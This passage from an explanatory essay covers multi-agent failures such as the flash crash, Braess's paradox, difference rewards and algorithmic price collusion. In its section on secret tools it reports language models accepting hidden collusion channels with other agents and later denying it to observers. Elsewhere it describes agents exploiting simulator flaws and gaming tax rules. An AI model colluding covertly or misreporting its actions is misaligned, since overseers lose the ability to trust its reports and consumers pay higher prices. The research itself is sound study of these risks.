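Aldrich and colleagues tested whether orders far from the current price affect it. Using every order-book message for the E-mini, they found little or no relationship between imbalances in these distant orders and later prices. They consider it highly unlikely that Sarao caused the crash, and find the regulators' original account consistent with the data. They cannot rule out that a trading program watched for distant orders and withdrew because of them, since nobody outside the trading firms knows the programs' rules. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing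 and wire fraud in 2016, but his plea did not settle how much his orders had contributed to the crash.

According to the complaint, Sarao used the software on more than 400 trading days, but a crash of this size happened on only one of them, which suggests that spoofing alone was not enough to cause it. The fund's sale and the high-frequency traders' usual behaviour were not enough either. The evidence therefore supports accidental steering better than it supports any single culprit, but it doesn't show how much each cause contributed, because nobody can rerun the afternoon without one of them.

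### Braess's paradox

In 1968, the mathematician Dietrich Braess showed that adding a road can slow everyone down, even if every driver chooses the fastest route. In the standard example, 4,000 drivers travel from Start to End through either town A or town B. The roads from Start to A and from B to End are narrow, and each takes N/100 minutes, where N is the number of drivers on it. The roads from A to End and from Start to B are wide and always take 45 minutes.

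Each route has one narrow and one wide road, so the drivers split evenly. With 2,000 on each route, the trip takes 2,000/100 + 45 = 65 minutes.

Now a link opens from A to B that takes no time to cross. The first driver to use it goes from Start to A, across to B, and on to End, which takes 20 + 0 + 20 = 40 minutes. Others follow, and the narrow roads fill up. When all 4,000 drivers use the link, each narrow road takes 40 minutes and the trip takes 80. No driver can save time by returning to an old route, because a narrow road and a wide road together take 40 + 45 = 85 minutes.

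If every driver ignored the link, each would save 15 minutes. The best plan for the group would send 500 drivers over it. Those 500 would need 45 minutes and the other 3,500 would need 67.5, for an average of about 64.7. But any of the 3,500 could save time by joining the 500, so the plan would not last without some way to limit the link's use.

Drivers count only their own time. When 4,000 cars use a narrow road, one more car adds a hundredth of a minute to each of the others' trips, or 40 minutes in total. A difference reward, which compares the group's result with what it would have been without the agent, would include those 40 minutes.

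Real examples are harder to establish. New York closed 42nd Street for Earth Day in 1990, and traffic reportedly flowed better than usual, but it was a Sunday and some people may have avoided the area. In *Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks*, Youn, Gastner and Jeong (2008) modeled drivers' choices on the street maps of Boston, London and New York. They estimated that drivers who each seek their own fastest route can spend up to 30 percent more time traveling than under the best plan for the group, and they identified streets whose closure would reduce delays. These estimates depend on assumed traffic levels and on how quickly each road slows as it fills.

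### Navigation apps and local streets

A navigation app that gives each user the fastest route automates the choice that drivers make in Braess's example. It also shows them minor roads that only residents used to know. In January 2018, the town of Leonia, New Jersey, near the George Washington Bridge, closed about 60 streets to non-residents at rush hour because apps were sending commuters through them. A judge struck down the restrictions later that year.

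Routing apps don't necessarily slow traffic overall. In *Negative Externalities of GPS-Enabled Routing Applications* (2016), Thai, Laurent-Brouty and Bayen modelled the Los Angeles road network with two kinds of driver, one with limited knowledge of the smaller roads. As more drivers used apps, average travel time and total distance driven both fell, but traffic increased in the towns beside the highways. Braess's paradox therefore did not dominate in that network, but the average travel time did not reflect the harm to residents of those towns.

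Google's own study, *Quantifying the Sustainability Impact of Google Maps* (Arora and colleagues, 2021), also found a benefit from the apps. It simulated traffic in Salt Lake City and found that users of the app's live directions saved 6.5 percent of their travel time on average. The simulation was based on conditions during the Covid-19 pandemic, and drivers are less likely to delay one another on emptier roads. Both studies are simulations. Measuring the effect directly would require something like a city where the app changed its advice at random, with sensors on the side streets as well as the highways.

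A navigation app with enough users could ease traffic overall by sending some of them on slower routes. But drivers who noticed might switch to a rival app that didn't do this, so the company would lose users by coordinating traffic.

### Why these failures are not collusion

Colluding sellers gain from their joint behaviour, but the two booksellers charged far more than any cartel would and presumably sold nothing. Profnath could cut its price by more than 99.99 percent without fear of retaliation, because it had been making no profit at the high price.

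Margrethe Vestager, then the European Union's competition commissioner, told the story of the book in a 2017 speech about algorithms and competition. The story shows that two programs can raise prices without any agreement. But pricing software that learns to keep prices high is a different problem, because its owners profit and have little reason to correct it.

Braess's example shows that a bad outcome can also be stable without collusion. No driver gains by changing route alone, so the 80-minute trip persists, yet all of them would be better off if the link closed. Some traders probably made money during the flash crash, but the crash did not depend on their sharing in a gain, and the company whose program sold fastest lost money. In such cases, the systems' owners usually want a remedy as much as anyone else does, but they lack information about the other systems or a way to act together.

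### AI agents that trade and shop

Language models could make such failures more likely if many people hand decisions to the same few models. Suppose 1,000 shoppers choose at random between two equally good shops. Each shop will almost always get between 450 and 550 customers. If all 1,000 instead use a model that picks whichever shop appears first, one shop gets every order and may run out of stock.

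Early experiments on financial decisions have been fairly reassuring. In the Federal Reserve paper *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) gave language models the task from an earlier laboratory study of herding among human traders. Each trader receives a private clue about an asset's value, sees what others have done, and decides whether to trade. The models relied mostly on their own clues and followed the crowd less than people had. However, they could be led to herd when they were instructed to maximise profit and following others was the profitable choice.

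That experiment gave the traders different clues. In a real market, thousands of agents might read the same company announcement and, if they run on the same model, interpret it the same way. They could then all sell at once without copying one another, so a model's resistance to herding would not prevent the sell-off.

Shopping experiments have found shared biases of this sort. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, simulated a market in which some agents bought for customers and others sold for businesses. The buying agents strongly preferred the first offer they received, so a fast reply was worth 10 to 30 times as much as a better offer. If real agents behaved like this, sellers would compete to answer first and have less reason to improve what they sell.

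Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, had models choose products from a mock shopping page and varied the layout. All the models favoured the top row, but they differed in which column they preferred. Several models buying in the same market would therefore share some errors but not others. Sellers can also exploit the models' preferences. When a seller's agent made small changes to a product description to suit the buying agents, the product's market share sometimes rose substantially. Both experiments used simulated shops, so the effects in real shops may differ.

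## Rewarding a group of learning agents: evidence from games

Shopping agents that belong to different customers get their rewards from different designers. An organisation that runs a whole group of agents, such as the routers in a network or a fleet of delivery robots, can choose every agent's reward and try to keep the agents from working against one another. Researchers have mostly studied this in games and simulations, where they can repeat a situation under different rewards and compare the results.

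### Three rewards for ten drivers

Suppose ten software agents each decide every morning whether to send a car down a road. If x of them use it, each of those gains 10 − x and the others gain nothing. The group's total gain is x(10 − x), which peaks at 25 when five agents use the road.

A selfish reward equals the agent's own gain. Each agent then does better by joining the road whenever it would gain anything there, so agents keep joining until nine use it. Each of the nine gains 1, for a total of 9.

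A shared reward gives every agent the group's total. This rewards an agent for helping the group, since the total rises from 24 to 25 when one of six cars leaves the road. But each agent's reward also depends on what the other nine did that morning. If one of the six leaves and two others happen to join, seven cars use the road and the total drops to 21. The agent that left sees its reward fall and may learn that leaving was a mistake, even though staying would have put eight cars on the road and cut the total to 16.

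A difference reward gives each agent the group's total minus what the total would have been without that agent. With six agents on the road, each agent's reward is 24 − 25, or −1, even though its own gain is 4. Staying away gives a reward of 0, so the agent learns to leave.

| Agents on the road | Each user's own gain | Group total | Each user's difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 24 | 3 |
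| 5 | 5 | 25 | 1 |
| 6 | 4 | 24 | −1 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 | −7 |

In this example, the difference reward works like a toll. Each user lowers the gain of each of the other x − 1 users by one point. Subtracting this total loss of x − 1 from the user's own gain of 10 − x gives a difference reward of 11 − 2x.

The general formula is Dᵢ = G(z) − G(z₋ᵢ), where z describes what all the agents do, G is the group's result and z₋ᵢ is z with agent i's part removed. It comes from David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer, who worked on it at NASA. Their paper *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (2011) calls it the "wonderful life utility", after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees the world as if he had never been born.

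They prove that agent i can raise this reward through its own actions only by improving the group's result. The second term doesn't depend on what i does, so any change in i's behaviour alters its reward and the group's result by the same amount. A shared reward also has this property, but subtracting the second term removes much of the variation that the other agents cause, which makes the effect of i's own actions easier to learn.

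### A crowded bar and a network of routers

Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer compared the three rewards on a bar-attendance problem in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* (1999). Every week, each of 168 agents picks one of seven nights to go to a bar. A night with y agents is worth y·e^(−y/6) to the group. This value is highest at six agents, so 168 is far more than the bar can comfortably hold over the week.

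When agents divided each night's value among those present, they spread out evenly, about 24 a night, and overcrowded every night. The group's average reward was 3.25. With a shared reward it was 6.01 after 2,000 weeks, and with a difference reward it was 13.05, close to the maximum of about 13.2. The shared reward eventually reached the best result, but it took 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long as the difference reward.

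The group's total is highest when six agents go on each of six nights and the other 132 all crowd into the seventh. Under the selfish reward, any one of those 132 would gain about 0.31 by moving to a quieter night. The move would lower the group's total by about 0.03, so the difference reward keeps the agent where it is. Difference rewards make agents pursue the group's objective, G, but don't correct a poor one, so a designer who cared about the 132 would have to write that into G.

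Wolpert and Tumer also tested difference rewards on simulated data networks. Conventional routers send each packet along the path with the lowest cost for that packet and ignore the delay it causes other packets. Costs per packet were up to 32 percent higher under this rule than with routers that learned from difference rewards. The learning routers also almost always avoided Braess's paradox. They achieved both results with only rough estimates of costs that the conventional routers received exactly.

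### Estimating what would have happened

The second term of the formula describes a situation that never occurred. At the bar, an agent can calculate this term from the attendance on the night it chose, by finding the night's value with one fewer guest. *Resource Abstraction for Reinforcement Learning in Multiagent Congestion Problems* (2019) notes that the term can be calculated directly only in particular domains, and that elsewhere the designer has to estimate it.

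One way is to rerun a simulator with the agent's action changed. *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (2017) points out that this takes a separate simulation for every agent, and that the designer must pick a default action to replace the real one. The default is obvious for a driver choosing whether to use a road. But if the car is already on a motorway, the designer could remove it, stop it or keep it at its current speed, and each choice gives a different reward. *Look Back* (2026) counts 1 + K evaluations per round for K agents, so a group of 60 needs 61.

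Moghaddasi (2026) built a simulator for this purpose in *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark*. Eight agents, acting as hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft, fight a fire that spreads partly at random across a grid. The program can save any moment and replay it with the same random events but without one agent's water or firebreak. That agent's difference reward is the amount of burning it prevented in that step. With the same learning algorithm, the average burn score, a measure of how much of the map burned and for how long, was 26.6 percent under a shared reward and 20.9 percent under difference rewards. Difference rewards did better in all eight pairs of runs.

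A method that needs less computation trains a second network, called a critic, to predict the team's result, then measures how the prediction changes with each agent's action. In the wildfire simulator, this did no better than the shared reward. The critics predicted the team's results well, but the credit they gave to individual actions was 9 to 42 times larger than replay showed. Chance in how the fire spreads can change the result far more than one agent's choice does, so a critic can predict the result accurately while badly misjudging each agent's contribution. This evidence comes from one preprint about one simulated task. If it holds more widely, it is a problem for deployed systems, because an operator can't rewind a real road or market and usually has to learn from data what would have happened if an agent had acted differently.

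Even an exact difference reward can mislead when agents duplicate one another. If two crews wet the same patch of forest in the same way, each earns zero because removing either one changes nothing, even though the patch would burn if both left. When a task needs two agents at once, the first to arrive also earns nothing. Moghaddasi describes a remedy by Rahmattalabi and others (2016) that also measures how the result would change if copies of the agent were present.

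### When agents change their behaviour together

The proof covers the case where one agent changes its behaviour while the rest stay the same. Wolpert and colleagues say that their condition does not apply to changes by several agents at once.

The ten drivers can still gain by colluding. When five use the road, each user's difference reward is 1, so if the ten take turns, they average 0.5 a day. If they agree to send only three cars, each user earns 5 and the average triples to 1.5, but the total that the designer cares about falls from 25 to 21. A driver who broke the agreement by adding a fourth car would earn 3 that day instead of nothing, so the agreement lasts only if the others can deter this, as rival sellers do when they punish a price cut.

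Economists know the same weakness from Vickrey-Clarke-Groves auctions, in which each bidder's profit equals its contribution to the overall result. *Designing Coalition-Proof Reverse Auctions over Continuous Goods* (2017) gives an example of profitable collusion under this rule. A simpler example is a city that needs two boilers. A large firm offers the pair for 10, and two small firms can each supply one at a cost of 4. If the small firms bid their true costs, the city pays each of them 6. If only one bids 0, it still gets 6, but the other's payment rises to 10. If both bid 0, each gets 10, and the city pays 20 for boilers the large firm offered for 10.

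*Strategy-proof Budgeting via a VCG-like Mechanism* (2023) argues that such coalitions may not form under its budgeting rule, because honesty is always each member's single best choice, so members can't trust one another. This argument is weaker for learning agents that meet every day, since they can punish a member who goes back to being honest.

### Apples, ramps and taxes

Three older experiments, all with agents that learned from scratch, show how much a group's behaviour can depend on things the reward doesn't mention.

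Leibo and others at DeepMind (2017) studied what they called sequential social dilemmas. In a social dilemma, each player does better by acting selfishly, but everyone does worse if all of them act selfishly. "Sequential" means that cooperating takes a course of action instead of a single move. In their game Gathering, two agents collect apples worth one point each. An agent can also fire a beam, which earns no points but removes the other agent from the game for a while after two hits.

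When apples grew back quickly, the agents mostly left each other alone. When apples were scarce, the same kind of agent with the same reward learned to fire far more often, because removing a rival left more apples to collect. A designer who had tested the agents only when apples were plentiful would have thought them harmless. The effect of greater capability depended on the game. Larger networks fired more in Gathering but cooperated more in a second game, where two wolves earned more by catching prey together. In both games, the larger networks learned whichever behaviour was harder to carry out.

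In the hide-and-seek experiment by Baker and others at OpenAI (2019), the hiders scored when all of them were out of sight, and the seekers scored when they could see any hider. The hiders learned to build shelters from movable boxes. The seekers then learned to push ramps against the walls and climb over, and the hiders learned to lock the ramps in place beforehand. After about 380 million games, the seekers learned to use a locked ramp to climb on top of a box and ride the box to the shelter, which the researchers had not planned for. This worked because the simulator let an agent move a box while standing on it. The hiders responded by locking the boxes too.

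The reward and the simulator had stayed the same since the first game, but each team's progress changed the problem the other faced. This kept pushing both teams into parts of the simulator that nobody had checked. In the earlier example of the boat that circled a lagoon for points, a single learner was enough to find a flaw. With two teams, a flaw can stay harmless for hundreds of millions of games until one team has a use for it.

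The AI Economist, by Zheng and others at Salesforce (2020), added a planner, a learner that sets the rules. Simulated workers gathered wood and stone, traded them and built houses for income. The planner set their tax rates and received a reward for combining high output with equal incomes. Some workers learned to alternate between high and low earnings from one tax period to the next, which lowered their average tax.

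This trick lowers the total tax only if a higher slice of income is taxed at a lower rate than a slice below it. Suppose the rate is 40 percent on the first 100 and 20 percent above that. A worker who earns 100 in each of two years pays 80 in total, but one who earns 200 in the first year and nothing in the second pays 60.

The planner learned while the workers were adapting, so its tax schedule took their gaming into account. Even with that gaming, the schedule scored 16 percent higher on the combined measure than a well-known tax formula from the economist Emmanuel Saez. This is encouraging for designers who can simulate the response to a rule before they adopt it. However, real taxpayers have options that the game did not include, such as moving abroad or hiring an accountant.

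### Language models offered a secret advantage

Researchers now run similar games with language models, which are already trained and usually get their objective as an instruction. Akata and others (2025) had GPT-4 play repeated two-player games. In the prisoner's dilemma, it never cooperated again after the other player defected once, a kind of punishment that can hold a cartel together. Agrawal and others (2025) simulated an auction market and found that sellers colluded more when they could message one another.

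In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) tested whether a model will accept a means of colluding when it is free to refuse. They used two games with four players each. In Liar's Bar, players lay cards face down and state what the cards are, and only the next player may challenge the claim. Whoever loses a challenge risks elimination. In Cleanup, players collect apples from an orchard that stops producing if nobody cleans a nearby river, but cleaning earns nothing. Players can also freeze a neighbour for five steps.

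Before playing, a model was offered either a private message channel or private strategic hints to share with one partner of its choice. The standard offer described the tool as secret and unfair to the other players. The offer took effect only if the partner also agreed.

Ten of the twelve models in the main test accepted both tools at least 98 percent of the time. The other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, always refused. Zeng and Rudzicz then described the same tools neutrally, as private and exclusive but without calling them unfair, and ran a further test on four newer models. The table shows how often each model accepted, in percent.

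| Model | Channel, "unfair" | Hints, "unfair" | Channel, neutral | Hints, neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0 | 0 | 58 | 90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 49 |
| GPT-5.5 | 10 | 28 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 68 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 56 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

Under the same neutral wording, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted harmless tools open to all players at most 37 percent of the time, so a neutral description alone was not enough to make the models accept a tool. The objective affected some models' choices. When Zeng and Rudzicz removed the instruction to maximise survival and points, GPT-4.1's acceptance of the unfair hints fell from 100 to 14 percent, though it still always accepted the channel. All eight open-weight models accepted or refused exactly as before.

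Doing harm with a tool goes well beyond accepting it, and the evidence on harm comes only from four small models. In Liar's Bar, players with the channel used it to reveal their cards and to promise not to challenge each other. Their challenge rate fell from 97.6 to 30.7 percent, and their average score rose from about 10 to 32 points a game. The hints also worked, but they told players not to challenge their partners, so those games partly measured obedience.

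The results in Cleanup are harder to call collusion, which differs from mere damage partly because its members benefit. After two players began using the channel, the other two players' average fell from 5.54 to 0.32 apples a game. The allies' own average went from 6.79 to 5.87, a change that could be due to chance. The four players together collected about half as much as before. Zeng and Rudzicz reply that the allies' running totals stayed above those in games without the tool, but the per-game averages show no clear benefit to the allies.

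Another possible objection is that Liar's Bar is a game about deception, so a player offered a secret channel may reasonably treat it as part of the game. Zeng and Rudzicz tested one version of this objection by no longer attributing the tool to the game's designer. Most models accepted it about as often as before, but the setting was still recognisably a game.

The models' later reports are harder to excuse in this way. In a follow-up, the researchers asked models that had accepted a secret tool whether they had done so. The models denied it in 72 of 456 cases, nearly all of them cases where the model had been told that the observer couldn't check the record. Claude Opus 5 never denied it. Claude Sonnet 5 denied it every time it was told the record couldn't be checked, but it usually denied taking permitted tools as well, so its denials were not specific to collusion. An operator who wants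 to know which agents have a private channel should therefore check the system's logs instead of asking the agents.

### From games to deployed systems

A game can show that a mechanism is possible. The hide-and-seek experiment showed that competition alone can lead agents to exploit a flaw in a simulator, which a designer might have doubted beforehand. Games are much weaker evidence of how often a mechanism occurs elsewhere, because researchers choose the payoffs. In Gathering, the amount of aggression depends on how fast apples grow back, and no one knows which setting corresponds to a given market.

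Interaction also becomes complicated quickly as the number of players grows, which Manheim illustrates with poker. Even without betting, adding a third player to two-player Texas Hold'em raises the number of possible deals from 2.8 trillion to 3.3 quadrillion. Betting adds far more possibilities, since each player must also interpret the others' bets. Poker still has fixed rules, while a deployed system's surroundings can change in ways its designer never specified.

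Manheim notes that agents learning by playing against copies of themselves can also reinforce mistakes in their model of the world, because the feedback that should correct those mistakes comes from the same mistaken model. A driving agent trained only among its own copies might learn that other cars always yield at a junction, and do well until it meets a human driver who doesn't yield.

The results on difference rewards also depend on one designer controlling every agent. Wolpert and Tumer (1999), in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, contrast this with an economy, where people already have goals and the law can only add incentives, as antitrust rules do. If the owners of two competing shops each choose the reward for their own pricing software, neither has a reason to subtract the harm it does to the other shop, let alone to customers.

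## How pricing algorithms reach high prices without an agreement

In simulations where two rival shops each reward their pricing software for the shop's own profit, the programs often end up charging well above the competitive price, even though they have no instruction to cooperate and exchange no messages. Researchers broadly agree on this result but disagree about whether the programs learn to punish price cuts or fail to find profitable ones.

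### Two sellers and 15 prices

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated a market in which two sellers offer similar but not identical products that cost 1 each to make. In every period, both set their prices at the same time, and each buyer chooses one of the products or neither. The first seller's share of buyers is

q₁ = w₁ / (w₁ + w₂ + 1), where wᵢ = e^(4(2 − pᵢ))

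and p₁ and p₂ are the two prices. The 1 stands for the option of buying neither product. Economists call this logit demand. The seller's profit is its margin times its share, (p₁ − 1)q₁.

The competitive price is 1.473. When both sellers charge it, each earns about 0.223, and neither can raise its profit for that period by changing only its own price. A monopolist that owned both products would charge 1.925 and earn about 0.337 on each. If two separate sellers charged 1.925, either could cut its price to 1.66 and earn about 0.41, while the other's profit would drop to 0.20.

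The algorithms choose from 15 evenly spaced prices between 1.43 and 1.97. Each one stores only the prices that both sellers charged in the previous period, so it has 15 × 15 = 225 possible states. For each state, it keeps an estimate of how good each of the 15 prices would be, which makes a table of 3,375 entries.

### How Q-learning updates the table

In Q-learning, the entry Q(s, a) estimates the total discounted profit from charging price a in state s and choosing the best-looking price from then on. After each period, the algorithm changes only the entry it has just used:

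new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [π + δ max Q(s′, a′)]

Here π is the profit the algorithm has just earned, s′ is the state that follows, and the last term uses the highest entry for that state. In the version that Calvano and colleagues studied most closely, the learning rate α is 0.15 and the discount factor δ is 0.95.

Suppose both sellers charged 1.78 last period. The algorithm's entry for charging 1.78 again is 6.46, the discounted value of earning 0.323 every period. Its entry for cutting to 1.66 is 6.50, so it makes the cut and earns 0.352. But the best entry for the new state, in which it charged 1.66 and its rival 1.78, is only 6.00, because low profits have usually followed. The new entry for the cut is 0.85 × 6.50 + 0.15 × (0.352 + 0.95 × 6.00) = 6.43. This is below 6.46, so the next time both sellers have charged 1.78, the algorithm will keep its price unless it experiments.

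Each algorithm experiments by sometimes picking a price at random. The probability of a random pick starts at 100 percent and falls to 67 percent after 100,000 periods and about 2 percent after a million. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of settings and treated a session as finished once neither algorithm's preferred price in any state had changed for 100,000 periods. No general theorem guarantees that a session will settle like this, because each algorithm is learning about a rival that is also learning. Nearly all the sessions did settle, after some 400,000 to several million periods.

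### How high the prices went

Calvano and colleagues measure the result with a profit index, which is 0 if the sellers earn the competitive profit and 1 if they earn the monopoly profit. It averaged between 0.70 and 0.90 across all the learning and exploration rates they tried, and about 0.85 in the main version.

Other researchers use a collusion index based on price:

index = (average price − competitive price) / (monopoly price − competitive price)

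With the prices above, an index of 0.668 means an average price of 1.473 + 0.668 × (1.925 − 1.473), or about 1.775. At that price, each seller earns about 0.322, which is 86 percent of the way from the competitive profit to the monopoly profit. A price index of 0.67 and a profit index of 0.85 therefore correspond to much the same market. The profit index is higher because profit grows little as the price nears the monopoly level.

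Adding sellers weakens the effect but doesn't remove it. The profit index was 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four. It was 0.70 when the algorithms could choose from 100 prices instead of 15.

### A forced price cut

Calvano and colleagues tested for collusion in the strict sense, in which sellers deter one another from cutting prices. Once the algorithms had settled, they forced one to cut its price for a single period, then let both follow the strategies they had learned.

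If both sellers had been charging 1.78 before the forced cut, the other seller responded by lowering its price by about 13 percent, to roughly 1.54. Both prices then rose gradually, and the price war usually ended after five to seven periods. The forced cut lowered the seller's discounted profit by 3 to 4 percent on average and was unprofitable in more than 95 percent of cases. Calvano and colleagues concluded that the algorithms had learned to punish price cuts.

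Two other results fit this explanation. After a small forced price cut, both sellers charged even less than the cut price before prices recovered. Prices that were simply drifting back to their resting point would be unlikely to fall further first. Prices also came close to the competitive level when punishment could not work, either because the algorithms had no memory of past prices or because they gave little weight to future profit. At a discount factor of 0.35, the profit index was 0.16, and the coarse price grid alone could account for about 0.12 of that. The index rose slightly at even lower discount factors, which the theory of punishment does not predict. Calvano and colleagues think this happened because the discount factor also affects how quickly the algorithms learn.

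### The same test with learning switched off

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learning algorithms in the same market. The average price index was 0.668, so the high prices were easy to reproduce. They then switched off learning and experimentation and repeated the forced price cut. The other seller lowered its price in 1,013 of the pairs, and the cut was unprofitable in 946.

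They also forced one seller to raise its price to the monopoly level. The other seller had no reason to punish a rise that brought it more customers, yet in 960 pairs it lowered its price, from about 1.78 to about 1.51 on average. Both prices then returned to their old level, as they did after a cut. Epivent and Lambin had already found price wars after price rises in the same market. As Lopes de Moraes and De Losso acknowledge, a strategy that punishes any departure from the usual price could still deter cuts. But because the other seller also lowers its price after a rise, lowering it after a cut can't show that the algorithm has recognised the cut as a threat.

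The return to high prices is also weaker evidence than it seems. Without learning or experiments, the last two prices determine the next two, so each pair follows a fixed route through the 225 states and must eventually repeat itself. In each of 914 pairs, every route ended at the same prices or the same cycle of prices, so the pair would have returned to its old prices after any disturbance. Even pairs with random tables returned to their old prices 70 percent of the time. Training still has an effect, since trained pairs returned 99 percent of the time and took about 5 periods instead of 14.

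Instead of cutting its price once and returning to its old strategy, a seller could also, for example, stay slightly below its rival while the rival's price recovers. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated the most profitable plan for each algorithm with its rival's strategy held fixed. On average, this plan earned 17.5 percent more than the algorithm's own strategy. Only 124 of the 2,048 algorithms were already earning as much as they could. On this evidence, prices stay high because neither seller tries a more profitable plan, even though one usually exists.

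Finally, they paired algorithms from different training runs. The price index fell from 0.669 to 0.134, which corresponds to a price of about 1.53. An algorithm that had learned a general rule for cooperating and punishing should have been able to apply it with a new partner. When Calvano and colleagues re-paired their algorithms, the profit index similarly fell from 0.85 to about 0.20. Those algorithms kept learning, however, and profits recovered in less than a tenth of the original training time, though to a somewhat lower level than before. Separating a pair of sellers may therefore lower prices only temporarily.

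The two studies disagree about how close the algorithms come to the best strategy. Calvano and colleagues report that in about half of their main sessions, both algorithms were responding as well as possible to each other at the prices they reached. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found only one such pair in 1,024. They suspect that the earlier check looked only at single price changes, not at longer plans. They also trained their algorithms differently, for a fixed two million periods with a restart from random prices every 10,000. When they trained five pairs by the original stopping rule, the best plan still gained 10.4 percent, but five pairs are too few to settle the disagreement. Such gains also assume that the rival never learns to respond.

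The forced price cut is therefore not enough to establish collusion in the strict sense, though the high prices themselves are not in dispute. If punishment makes every price cut a loss, keeping prices high is exactly what a reward for profit alone encourages. If a more profitable plan exists, the software is missing profit, and a designer who finds that plan has good reason to use it.

### When both sellers learn the wrong lesson together

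Several other explanations don't depend on punishment. Martino Banchio and Giacomo Mantegazza propose one in which two algorithms that learn side by side make correlated errors about what each price is worth. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso consider this work a candidate explanation for their own results.

In the earlier example of retaliation, each seller earned 10 a week when both charged the high price, 6 when both charged the low one, and 16 for undercutting alone. If a seller who is undercut earns nothing, the low price earns more in any single week, whatever the rival charges. But suppose the two sellers have tended to change prices at about the same time. When a seller charged the low price, its rival did too in 80 percent of weeks, so the low price earned 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 16 = 8 on average. When it charged the high price, its rival did too in 90 percent of weeks, for an average of 9.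 An algorithm that compares these averages will choose the high price. The Q-learning agents in the study by Krueger and colleagues made a similar mistake when they played against their own previous moves.

This effect depends on details that a designer might choose for unrelated reasons. Banchio and Mantegazza found that it occurs when learning is slow enough and can disappear if the learning rate works differently. John Asker and others found that short-sighted algorithms reach competitive prices if, after each period, they also update their estimates for the prices they did not charge. A seller that made this change would get better estimates and could win customers from a rival that kept its price high, but if both sellers made it, both would earn less. Neither has an obvious reason to look for the fault in its algorithm, because the high price earns more in its own records.

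### Demand models that leave out the rival's price

*Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (Baek, Farias and Wu, 2026) studies simpler software of a kind that, according to the paper, many firms use. The software fits a demand curve to the seller's own past prices and sales, without accounting for what rivals charge. It then sets the price that would earn the most on that curve, and repeats the process as new sales come in.

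Suppose a seller's true sales are 100 − 10p + 5r, where p is its own price and r is its rival's, and the product costs nothing to make. The competitive price is 6.67, and the two sellers' combined profit is highest when both charge 10. If the rival's price has stayed near 6.67 whatever the seller did, each increase of 1 in the seller's price has lost it 10 sales, so its pricing software chooses 6.67. If the two prices have always risen and fallen together, each increase appears to lose only 5 sales, because the rival's increase sends some customers back. The software then fits the curve 100 − 5p and chooses 10.

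Prices can move together even if the sellers set their first prices at random and independently. If both begin with prices that average 5, each seller infers from its records that it should charge more. Both then raise their prices over the same period, so each loses fewer sales than it would if it had raised its price alone. Baek and colleagues prove that prices end up above the competitive level when the sellers' average starting prices are similar enough and are all above or all below that level. With two sellers, at least a quarter of the possible pairs of starting averages meet this condition. If both sellers start from the same average below the competitive price, their prices can reach the monopoly level, given enough time and little random variation at the start. Prices also rose above the competitive level in simulations based on the Greater Boston rental market that used a more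 realistic demand model and shorter learning periods.

A designer who checked the software's forecasts might find nothing wrong, as with the lender whose forecasts matched the defaults they caused. In the example, the fitted curve predicts 50 sales at a price of 10, and the seller gets 50. But if the seller cut its price to 7.5 while its rival stayed at 10, its revenue would rise from 500 to 562.5. Rewarding profit does not make the software find this opportunity if its demand model cannot represent it.

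Omitting the rival's price can't explain the results of Calvano and colleagues, because their algorithms observe it. The two explanations apply to different kinds of software, and both could be right.

### Two copies that ignore each other

An algorithm can also ignore rivals without fitting a demand curve. A bandit algorithm, for example, can simply record the average profit from each price it has tried and favour the price with the highest average. Baek and colleagues describe a study by Karsten Hansen, Kanishka Misra and Mallesh Pai (2021) in which two sellers run the same algorithm of this kind in a market without random changes in demand. After two rounds, the two copies have identical records, and from the third round they always set the same price. Neither can then learn what it would earn by undercutting the other, because whenever one lowers its price, the other does too.

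This coordination is fragile. Martin Bichler and others proved that a different class of bandit algorithms reaches competitive prices. A designer who wants only profit might choose between the two classes for speed or convenience, without knowing that the choice affects what customers pay. The result may also depend on what a rival's designer has chosen.

### Learning time and trading

The table-based algorithms of Calvano and colleagues learn too slowly for most shops. They need hundreds of thousands of periods, which would take several years even if each period lasted only a few minutes, although prices start to rise well before learning is complete. A firm could train its software in a simulated market first, but the re-pairing experiments suggest that much of what the software learned there would not work against a new rival.

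Financial markets are faster, and Calvano and colleagues point out that algorithms could interact millions of times there within days or even hours. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) reports that Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji (2024) found that speculators who use Q-learning to trade could sustain profits above the competitive level. The pricing results don't carry over directly, since supply and demand work differently in financial markets and traders usually have less power over prices.

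### Language models that set prices

Language models avoid the long training period because they are already trained. Fish and colleagues (revised August 2026) used GPT-4 to set each seller's price in the market of Calvano and colleagues. In each of 300 periods, the model received up to 100 periods of past prices, along with its seller's sales and profits. It then set a price and wrote plans and insights for its next turn. It was given its seller's production cost but not the demand formula, and the sellers could communicate only through their prices.

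Each model's instructions made maximising long-run profit its top priority, and ended in one of two ways. The cautious version told the model not to "take actions which undermine profitability". The exploratory version suggested trying risky or aggressive options and added that charging less than a competitor usually means selling more. Over 21 runs with each version, both led to prices above the competitive level, but the cautious version led to substantially higher prices and to profits close to the monopoly level. Ignorance that a lower price usually sells more does not explain the difference, because models with the cautious instructions also answered this correctly when asked.

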